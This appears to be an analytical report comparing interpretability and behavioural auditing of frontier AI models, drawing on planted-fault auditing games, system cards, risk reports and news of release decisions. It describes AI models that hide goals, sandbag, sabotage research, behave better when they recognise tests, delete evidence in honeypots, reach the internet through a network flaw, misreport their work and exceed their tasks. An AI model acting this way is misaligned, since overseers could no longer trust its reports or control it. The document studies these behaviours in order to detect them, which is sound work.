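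*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that decision-makers identify the simplifications they rely on and ask whether each is "true enough" for the decision. This formula is probably true enough to show that a job is a poor use of two weeks when its effect is much smaller than those of the alternatives. It is not accurate enough to certify that a model has a 0.7 per cent chance of causing serious harm, or to choose between options with estimated risks of 0.70 and 0.75 per cent.

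### What each position assumes

People who would put interpretability first expect extra behavioural tests to add little to *d*, and safeguards to lower *h* only for a while. If both are true, interpretability does not have to be very good to be the best use of the time, but it must catch some of the models that the tests miss. Amodei's argument is weakest on this point for a launch in the near future, because he expects reliable tools to take years.

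People who would put other methods first assume that safeguards can lower *h* by a large fraction within weeks, even against a model trying to get round them. They expect interpretability to add little in the same time. Segerie also assumes a large overlap, since he thinks ordinary prompting will usually find deception first. If he is right about the overlap, interpretability would fall well short of the break-even point even with quite accurate tools.

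Supporters of a mixed portfolio assume that different methods miss different faults and that each method becomes less useful after the first few weeks. Both assumptions favour dividing the time. In the example, spending two of the six weeks on each of safeguards, interpretability and alignment training would reduce the risk to 0.42 per cent, if the effects did not interfere with each other.

Behavioural tests miss some faults, and much of the disagreement is about what fraction of these today's interpretability tools can find. Researchers can partly measure this by planting faults in models and asking teams with different tools to find them.

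## What controlled tests show about internal and behavioural auditing tools

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what auditors should find and can count how often they find it. If the researchers give some auditors white-box tools and others only black-box tools, they can also see whether the white-box tools help auditors find anything extra.

### The auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known such test in 2025. They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden goal of exploiting errors in a reward model (the system that rates a model's answers during training) to get high scores. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists some of the odd habits that resulted, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. Auditors had to find the single goal behind all these habits, and the researchers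 had trained the model not to reveal that goal.

Three of the four teams won. The winners could examine the model's weights and training data, while the losing team could only send it prompts. This result is limited as evidence for white-box tools, because it doesn't show how much of the winners' advantage came from looking inside the model and how much came from searching its training data.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic introduced an AI agent that could play it repeatedly, using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. The agent won 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to settle too early on one explanation, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. They found that interpretability tools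 and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were key to winning. However, they had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the model's odd behaviour back to the training data that caused it. This method may not help much with a real model, because the harmful data could be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

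In May 2026 Anthropic reported that auditors without the training data won the game less than 3 per cent of the time with older interpretability tools, and between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with a new white-box tool, the natural language autoencoder. This tool uses two extra copies of the model. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The developers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible, so the text has to contain much of the information in the original.

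This is some of the best evidence that a white-box tool can find a motive that other methods miss, but the gain is modest. If auditors with the new tool still win every run they would have won without it, they win only 9 to 15 per cent of the runs they would otherwise have lost. That is below the break-even share of 30 per cent in the earlier example, although a company could improve its chances by running many auditors on the same model.

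The text can also be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations sometimes contained invented details but usually got the theme right. For example, an explanation of a passage about a dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so auditors can look for repeated themes and check them in other ways.

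### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A tool might do well on one model for reasons that do not apply to others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours were obvious in most conversations, such as flattering the user. Others appeared only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

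Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for each behaviour. They trained two on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two on 40,000 invented documents about a model with the behaviour. Before any further training, the document-trained models confessed to the behaviour in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts, and the conversation-trained models in response to about 9 per cent. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method, which relied only on examples of the model keeping its secret, or a stricter one, which also penalised confessions.

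The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and change the model's general instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each configuration.

Three of the black-box tools changed how the agent could prompt the model. Prefilling let the agent write the start of the model's answer, user sampling had the model write a message as if it were the user, and text completion had the model continue a piece of text outside any conversation. Each also came in a scaffolded version, in which a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the answers. A seventh black-box tool gave the agent the results of Petri, an automated system that tests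 models for bad behaviour in long conversations.

Two of the five white-box tools were steering vectors, one meant to make the model more honest and the other to make it more likely to confess. The other three were sparse autoencoders (SAEs); the logit lens, which shows which words a model would be most likely to output if its computation stopped partway through; and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to make a user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed both the aim of the game and the secret word.

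| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| One of these three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri results | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Average of the five white-box tools | about 35% |

The last figure combines Sheshadri and colleagues' averages for the different types of model. On average, then, adding a white-box tool to chat made no difference. Steering towards honesty lowers the average, but the other four white-box tools still average only 38 to 39 per cent.

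The training method had a large effect on these results. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the agent succeeded 40.2 per cent of the time with chat alone. White-box tools raised this to an average of 46.9 per cent, and scaffolded text completion raised it to 86.6 per cent. Text completion probably did so well because these models had learned their behaviour from documents, and the tool had them continue documents. On conversation-trained models, its average success rate works out at only about 31 per cent.

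The hardest models were trained on conversations and had the stricter training against confession. On these, no tool raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points above chat alone, and nine of the 12 tools lowered it. White-box tools lowered it by an average of 3.8 points on these models and 3.5 points on document-trained models with the stricter training. A developer does not know which of these groups its own model most resembles, so it should not expect the 58 per cent success rate on that model.

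White-box tools still helped a great deal in some cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. The SAE picked out features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. However, the agent also succeeded in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion, so an auditor who already had either method would have gained little from the white-box tools.

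None of the white-box tools helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes messages as a user, found it in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations. In these messages the model often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tested how it treated people from different companies.

The tools' design may partly explain this. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools returned results from the same 50 general prompts, and the agent could not choose others. A model that behaves differently only with Anthropic's researchers may look normal on these prompts, both internally and in its answers. The scaffolded black-box tools wrote new prompts each time and could use hints from the agent. The white-box tools might have done better if the agent had been able to point them at suspicious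 conversations.

AuditBench also did not give the agent a white-box tool together with a scaffolded black-box one, so it does not measure how many of the black-box tool's misses the white-box tool would catch. Nor does it include harmless models, so it does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on one. The agent could succeed with one correct guess out of ten, but the auditor of a real model would have to investigate all ten.

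### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools produced good evidence about a hidden behaviour, but the agent did no better when it had those tools. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found several causes.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use ordinary text completion, it never did. When it could prefill the model's responses, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have said anyway. Scaffolding helped because the agent no longer had to think of many good prompts itself.

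Noisy tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Agents with Petri's results asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. However, they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

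In other cases the agent saw the right evidence but did not recognise what it meant. One model wrote programs that gave the expected answers to particular tests without solving the problem. An SAE revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this specific behaviour.

A person can sometimes make better use of the evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and Bowman then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly using only behavioural evidence.

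The automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had flagged clear examples of sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but omitted them when it summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A company could therefore improve its audit without building new tools by giving an experienced person time to read such transcripts.

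### Models that hide what they do

Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteur models to conceal anything, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Their result is good evidence that behavioural tests can catch open sabotage, but we can infer little from it about models that hide their sabotage.

*How to train your model organism (2026)* planted biases in a set of models and measured how often each model mentioned its bias in its chain of thought. The correlation between this rate and the success of black-box audits was 0.79. If models write down less of their reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did, black-box audits may get worse. That would leave more faults for white-box audits to find, though they might not find them.

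White-box tools have also failed to reliably detect models that hide their abilities. The AI Security Institute ran a game in which one team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, and another team tried to detect this. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten methods, including prompting, probes and extra training meant to bring out hidden abilities, failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably.

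Shenoy and colleagues had more success by training models to describe their own behaviour. They made hundreds of versions of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single small set of extra weights that made each version report what it had learned. They then added these weights, called an introspection adapter, to models with unknown behaviours. This is a white-box method because it changes the model's internals, though auditors only have to read the model's answers.

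When the tool was tested on the sandbagging models, 33.0 per cent of the answers mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8 per cent for similar models that did not sandbag. An answer that mentions sandbagging is therefore useful but weak evidence of it. If the company initially thought there was a 5 per cent chance that a model was sandbagging, one such answer would raise that only to about 10 per cent.

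Shenoy and colleagues report that an agent with an introspection adapter succeeded 59 per cent of the time on AuditBench, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best earlier white-box tool. However, in Sheshadri and colleagues' corrected results, the best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time, so the adapter may be only about as good.

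Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a copy of the model from Marks's auditing game. The model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 odd behaviours, compared with two without the adapter, but never disclosed the motive behind them, which was to get high scores from a reward model. A company might learn from this that something had gone wrong in training, but still not know what the model would do in a new situation.

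Another approach is to compare a model with the version from before its final training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests a white-box and a black-box method. The white-box method takes the difference between the two models' weights and keeps only its strongest direction, where the planted behaviour seems to be concentrated. The black-box method compares the probabilities the two models give each possible next token and exaggerates the differences, which can bring out words the model would rarely write.

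The white-box method did much better than earlier methods on AuditBench's document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on conversation-trained ones. The black-box method performed about as well and did not always need the earlier version of the model. In this comparison, auditors could learn little more from the weights than from the output probabilities. The result is more useful to the developer, because many outside evaluators can access neither the weights nor the probabilities.

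### Behaviour that nobody planted

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internals. A fault that develops gradually over months of varied training may be more spread out, in which case tests on planted faults would overstate how well white-box tools work.

Shenoy and colleagues partly tested this by changing when the model learned its fault. The model reported the fault in 22 to 26 per cent of answers when they planted it after training the adapter, but in only 8 to 10 per cent when it was already in the base model used to train the adapter. Both faults were planted, but the second case is closer to that of a developer whose model developed a fault early in training.

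Planting a fault can also leave accidental clues. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a mistake in their training data had caused some models to invent a user reply at the end of an answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers train the models not to confess, while many natural faults are not hidden.

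*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on behaviour that nobody had planted in the model. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's ordinary answers, changed the prompt, and measured whether the behaviour changed. In one case, a model kept making a programming mistake, apparently because the names in the code were misleading. If so, changing the names should stop the mistake. The researchers then asked other agents to predict the results of these experiments. Some agents saw only the original transcript, and others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE.

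None of the three tools improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues had chosen each tool because it had helped in earlier tests with planted faults, so this is direct evidence that success in those tests may not transfer. The result held for two target models and three families of predicting models. The tools' output usually described both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that might have caused it, which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never described that part as the cause.

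This test does not cover the case where interpretability should be most valuable. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and the models had no apparent reason to hide their causes. White-box tools might add more when a model knows something it does not write down. Karvonen and colleagues still find it discouraging that the tools did not help with simple behaviours, whose causes are easy to check. They say in *Would this change your answer?* that it is unclear whether gains on planted faults carry over to natural ones.

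Researchers are improving the tools quickly, so some of these results may soon be out of date. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports raising the score from 0.076 to 0.205 on a test of whether an oracle's descriptions are specific enough to be useful, where guessing scores zero. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims their tool made and got better results on several auditing tasks. But they found that training it for longer could make it worse at some of these tasks. A team that judged the tool by how well it reconstructed activations, as Google DeepMind's team had done with its SAEs, might therefore keep training it past the point where it was most useful.

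### Why the results differ

Access to training data explains much of the difference between the 2025 game and later tests. The interpretability tools that did well in 2025 gave auditors something to search for in the data. AuditBench's agent had no training data to search, so similar clues helped it less. A developer has its own training data and should let the interpretability team search it. An outside evaluator without that data should expect less from the same tools.

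The auditors' tasks also differed. In Marks's game, they had to explain many odd habits with one motive, while in AuditBench they had to find the behaviour, and varying the prompts is a natural way to do that. White-box tools may be more useful for finding motives than for finding behaviour, but most of the evidence for this is the natural language autoencoder's results on a single model.

Who uses the tools also matters. The winning teams in 2025 were researchers, while AuditBench used a small AI model that often ignored its tools or misread the results. A stronger agent might get more from an SAE. But Karvonen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, for their main experiments and still found no benefit, so better agents may not be enough.

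Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals can deal with the important failures that behavioural methods miss. The tests so far support this view. White-box tools sometimes find faults that chatting with the model alone misses, but there is little evidence that they find many that the best black-box tools miss.

A company with six weeks until launch could measure this on its own model by planting a few different faults in copies of it, auditing them with scaffolded black-box tools, and giving the interpretability team the copies whose faults those tools miss. Some copies should have no planted fault, so that the company can count false alarms. If the team finds well under the break-even share of the missed faults, its time is probably better spent elsewhere, especially since natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. With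 only a few copies, the company could tell whether the share was closer to none or to half, but not whether it was 25 or 30 per cent.

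## What interpretability has contributed to actual releases

Before a real launch, nobody knows which faults the new model has, so the developer cannot tell how many of them an interpretability tool finds. But the documents that companies publish with their models sometimes describe what the interpretability team found and how the company responded. A finding might lead the company to retrain the model, strengthen its safeguards, state less confidence in its safety or delay the launch.

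Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of interpretability's role in releases. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believes was the first white-box audit of a frontier language model before release.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers started with a broad search for the features whose activity had increased most between an early checkpoint and the final model. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a checkpoint from the later part of training, when the model was learning to behave as an assistant, and then compared the two models on the same texts. Activity changed very little on ordinary documents. On tests for misalignment, several of the largest increases were in features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content, and another was in a feature for discussions of AI safety. The final model apparently represented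 these tests as artificial more strongly than the early checkpoint had.

The features might have been responding to the model's own words, since the model had also begun to write more often that it was being tested. To check this, the researchers measured the features in one set of tests only on the prompts, before the model had written anything. The feature for fake or suspicious content still rose more than any other.

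Models rarely do anything harmful after writing that they are being tested. Evaluators can exclude those runs, but this works only if the model mentions every test it recognises. The researchers wanted to know how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not recognise the tests.

They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features, and the other four were steering vectors built from pairs of contrasting texts, such as a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The researchers steered the model away from one direction at a time while it took the tests. They had to adjust the strength by trial and error, because weak steering did almost nothing and strong steering made the model incoherent.

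The main set of tests contained 100 honeypots. In one, the model plays an assistant that has been giving a company's confidential techniques to students. It reads emails about a coming inspection and learns of a maintenance period when it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Without steering, the model refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of testing, it began its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

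The table shows the highest rate of misaligned actions that steering away from any single direction produced on each set of tests.

| Tests | Responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Highest rate with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
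| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. Steering away from only some of them made it misbehave, mostly on 1 to 5 per cent of prompts. When the researchers steered the model along ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength, it never misbehaved. This is fairly good evidence that the misbehaviour was not caused just by disturbing the model.

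The figure of 8 to 9 per cent is the largest effect among 14 directions and represents only eight or nine prompts, all written to tempt the model, so it is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. Steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning, since the steered model deleted the confidential files without discussing whether it should. A direction meant to represent testing could also represent something about ethics, although Anthropic thinks this is unlikely for the ones it used.

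The zero is not a good estimate either. The honeypots were very similar to scenarios Anthropic had used in training, which may partly explain why the model did well.

Steering Sonnet 4.5 removed most of its apparent improvement over Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, but very little of it on the research sabotage tests. Both comparisons probably understate the improvement a little, because Sonnet 4 was tested without steering. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the improvement on some tests, but not all of it.

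The researchers also looked for evidence that did not depend on steering. They analysed 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier checkpoint, because the final model mentioned tests too often. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the suspicious features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This suggests that the model's unspoken recognition of tests affects its behaviour even without steering, but the features explained only a small part of the variation.

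None of this showed that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its evaluators. The search for changed features found none related to deception or secrecy, though Anthropic describes these experiments as "far from airtight". With steering, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. In a scenario about a mine that was poisoning nearby villages, for example, it kept production going because management had approved the system. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. If so, the cause is fairly innocent, but the tests still make the model look safer than it is.

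### What the audit added and what it changed

In transcripts, the model often said that it was in a test. Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception, according to Fortune (2025). Interpretability added to this behavioural evidence a rough measure of how much the awareness affected the model's behaviour, and evidence that it could have an effect even when the model did not mention it.

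The black-box method of exaggerating the differences between two models' outputs gave a similar hint. The researchers applied it to the scores that Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 gave each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + *α* × (new score − old score)

Setting *α* to 0 gives ordinary Sonnet 4.5, and setting it to 1 gives a model that differs from Sonnet 4 twice as much as Sonnet 4.5 does. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a case where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. Some information about the test was therefore present in Sonnet 4.5's output probabilities even when it did not appear in the text. But this method could not stop the model from recognising tests, so it could not show how the model would behave without that recognition.

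Anthropic's account of the audit describes no retraining in response to the findings, which do not seem to have affected the launch either. Anthropic explains its release decision almost entirely by the model's capabilities, such as how much it might help someone build a biological weapon. It applied the same protections it already used for Claude Opus 4.1, its most capable model at the time. The explanation gives no rate of misbehaviour under steering that would have delayed the launch, so it is unclear whether a worse result would have changed the decision.

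The audit changed how much confidence Anthropic placed in its tests. The company still thought Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy models released so far, partly because it behaved at least about as well as earlier models even under steering. But Anthropic warned that its tests might underestimate harmful behaviour and called for more realistic ones. It also recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release.

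Lower confidence in a test improves safety only if the developer acts on it, such as by improving the test or limiting the model's access. Suppose the company in the six-week example learns from such an audit that its behavioural tests would catch 50 per cent of seriously misaligned models, not 60 per cent. Its estimate of the risk rises from 1.0 to 1.25 per cent, but the model is as dangerous as before.

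Anthropic acknowledges that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough to predict its behaviour in the real world. It says staff also need to watch the model act normally in realistic, high-stakes situations.

### From a special investigation to a routine test

Five months later, in February 2026, steering had become part of Anthropic's ordinary testing. When the company assessed Claude Opus 4.6, its safety argument depended on a set of evaluations, and it ran most of them with and without steering to reduce the model's awareness of being evaluated. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have influenced how Anthropic tested later models more than it influenced Sonnet 4.5 itself.

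A team that already has suitable steering vectors can use interpretability before a launch with fairly few extra resources. It mainly needs enough computer time to run its tests twice, and it can compare the two sets of results using the same scoring system.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about being tested roughly as often as Opus 4.5, and that this had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on whether it cooperated with misuse or harmful instructions. Anthropic did not think this reasoning was hiding any important alignment problem, because the company had also made its tests more realistic and watched the model in early use. Interpretability supported Anthropic's stated confidence in this release.

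Anthropic has also used white-box methods to follow up odd behaviour that evaluators first noticed in a model's outputs. One of its system cards describes tests in which a model left out concerning information about the company. Researchers then monitored the model's features to investigate these omissions.

White-box work continued with more capable models. hugobowne's *Section 4b* summarises part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic presented analyses of the model's internals alongside behavioural tests of its ability to evade safeguards.

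The test awareness that the Sonnet 4.5 audit uncovered persists in Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that the newer model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Tests and real use also appear largely distinguishable in its internal representations. Anthropic says this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

Those modest effects are reassuring about Sonnet 5 but much less so about the tests, since a successor with bad goals could pass them by recognising that it was being tested. Steering might still expose such a model, but only if it suppressed that recognition completely. Anthropic suspects that models represent evaluation awareness in several complicated ways. Suppressing one of them may leave the others in place, so a test with steering that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

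### How much weight interpretability carries in an argument for release

A developer can present its reasons for releasing a model as a safety case, a practice that comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

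Two years earlier, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had described four kinds of safety argument an AI developer could make. The developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, it might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Interpretability is potentially most useful for the argument about trustworthiness, because hidden goals matter most there.

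Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to a safety case. It covers the risk that the model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's main concern is a dangerous goal that the model pursues consistently and tries to hide. Anthropic argues that its training is unlikely to produce such a goal, that its assessment found no sign of one, and that the model very probably could not have hidden one from that assessment. It does not think any of these claims is enough by itself.

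Interpretability plays only a small part in the argument about training. Anthropic relies mostly on its experience with Opus 4.5, a similar model that people had used widely without seeing signs of a consistent hidden goal. It also argues that its training tasks are too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. To check this, it asked Opus 4.5 to score the tasks from 0 to 100 for such incentives, and none scored above 18. Anthropic cites white-box work on recent models only as further reassurance and says the amount of it is limited.

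Interpretability is one of four sources of evidence in the assessment of Opus 4.6, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and testing by outsiders.

Interpretability matters most in the argument that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden a dangerous goal. Anthropic says the biggest challenge for its assessment is that a model might recognise the tests and behave differently. It addresses this partly through steering. It also gives the model the same instructions and tools that its staff use, bases scenarios on real work inside the company, and replaces simulated messages that look unrealistic.

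The rest of this argument is mainly about the model's limited abilities. Opus 4.6 succeeded only 18 per cent of the time when Anthropic told it to complete a harmful side task secretly while a monitor read its reasoning. Paraphrasing its written reasoning on mathematics problems did not make its answers worse, so it did not seem to be hiding useful information in the exact wording. It also made careless mistakes, such as deleting files, which Anthropic takes as indirect evidence that the model could not keep a secret perfectly across thousands of conversations.

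Anthropic also cites tests of its auditing methods on models with planted faults. In one exercise, an automated behavioural audit found 7 of 10 strange behaviours in an older Claude model. One of the three it missed was relevant to sabotage, as the model quietly did poor research in a way that looked like ordinary weakness. Only one of the major exercises, Marks's auditing game, used a model that researchers had worked hard to make difficult to catch.

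Anthropic says that interpretability cannot support the argument alone, because "we do not yet have a sufficient understanding of our models' internal states" to reach a definitive judgement from studying the model in isolation. It compares this limitation to that of neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out that a person is lying. One of the seven sections supporting the claim about hiding covers interpretability. Anthropic calls these investigations "exploratory" in the section's heading, which it also used in another risk report.

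Most of Anthropic's argument would hold without interpretability. The evidence about training, earlier models and limited abilities would be almost unchanged, but the answer to evaluation awareness would be noticeably weaker, because it would depend on how realistic the scenarios were and how much staff could learn from early use. Interpretability's role here is close to the supporting one Nanda describes, in which it makes another method more reliable.

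However, interpretability supports the part of the argument that METR disputed most, so steering had not settled the question for a well-informed outside reviewer.

Neither the white-box nor the behavioural evidence rules out the possibility that a model pursues a dangerous goal only in rare, untested situations. Anthropic assumes that some faults like this may remain in Opus 4.6, and expects any that someone planted by poisoning the training data to be especially hard to find. It relies on monitoring and security to limit the harm they could do.

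This argument appeared too late for outsiders to influence the launch. Anthropic had promised to publish the risk report shortly after the launch, and the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 dates the report to 10 February. METR reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, when customers were already using the model. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one, so the review may have improved the written argument.

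### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI proposed its own approach to safety cases on 29 September 2026. It covers reinforcement learning but not the later decisions to use a model inside the company or sell it. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the proposal consists of alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Much of the alignment part is about not rewarding bad behaviour by accident. OpenAI recommends checking training data with AI agents and human reviewers, and penalising models that exploit a faulty test. It also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which such recognition would block further progress. For containment, OpenAI recommends that developers have their own models attack the systems that isolate them. For monitoring, it proposes a live system that can alert someone on call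 and automatically pause a run.

The threshold for evaluation awareness would fill a gap in the Sonnet 4.5 audit by having a developer decide in advance how much awareness is too much. But a threshold based on what the model writes could miss cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's results suggest that a developer should also measure this recognition in the model's activations.

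OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought fully implementing it would be a large improvement. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers.

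OpenAI's clearest use of white-box methods is in monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations at every token it generates. When the classifiers detect something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions, any reasoning they can read and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

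The whole system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. At OpenAI's size, that is a lot of money, so the company evidently considers the monitoring worth paying for. The figure includes the AI investigators, which probably need much more computation than the classifiers, so it does not show what the classifiers cost by themselves.

The monitoring seems to have worked in at least one real incident. In September, a model in training used a mistake in the network's settings to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that the system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the model was still training. This is better evidence than the replay of the Hugging Face attack because nobody knew beforehand what the model would do. But the published account does not separate the activation classifiers'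 contribution from that of the systems that read the model's reasoning and actions, so a monitor without white-box tools might have caught it too.

Anthropic uses interpretability in its pre-release audits mainly to check whether behavioural tests are trustworthy, while OpenAI uses it in monitoring classifiers that help staff stop harmful actions as they happen. In the earlier formula, Anthropic's work mostly affects *d* and OpenAI's mostly affects *h*.

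Google DeepMind's account of its move away from sparse autoencoders is about choosing research projects and does not show what a white-box audit contributed to a particular release.

Most of the detailed evidence about audits therefore comes from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic chose the tests and the steering vectors, and it often used other Claude models to score the results. It also removed some text from the public version of the Opus 4.6 risk report, although it showed the full version to an internal review team and planned to show it to some outside reviewers. One reason to trust the main finding about Sonnet 4.5 is that it made Anthropic's new model look worse. But the same methods might work less well on other developers' models, and outsiders usually cannot check without access to the activations.

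### A release that behavioural tests stopped

The clearest recent case of a developer cancelling a release over safety involved no published white-box evidence. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not release the model because of what it had found in internal tests.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra did not always tell users accurately what it had or had not done, and sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

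Both of these faults are visible in behaviour. Staff can check whether a model reported its work honestly by comparing the report with a record of its actions, and whether it stayed within its task by looking at which tools and services it used. OpenAI may also have examined the model's activations, but it did not need to do so to find these problems.

Segerie predicted that developers would find deception through ordinary prompting, and in this case that seems right. But a model that was carefully hiding a long-term plan might have passed both tests.

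OpenAI also had a product reason to hold the model back, since a coding agent that uses unauthorised services and then misreports what it did is a poor product. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but Jain said it was hard to train an agent to keep working through obstacles while staying within its limits. As thezvi notes, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. It is much less clear what a company would do if its interpretability team found signs of a hidden goal in a model that customers liked.

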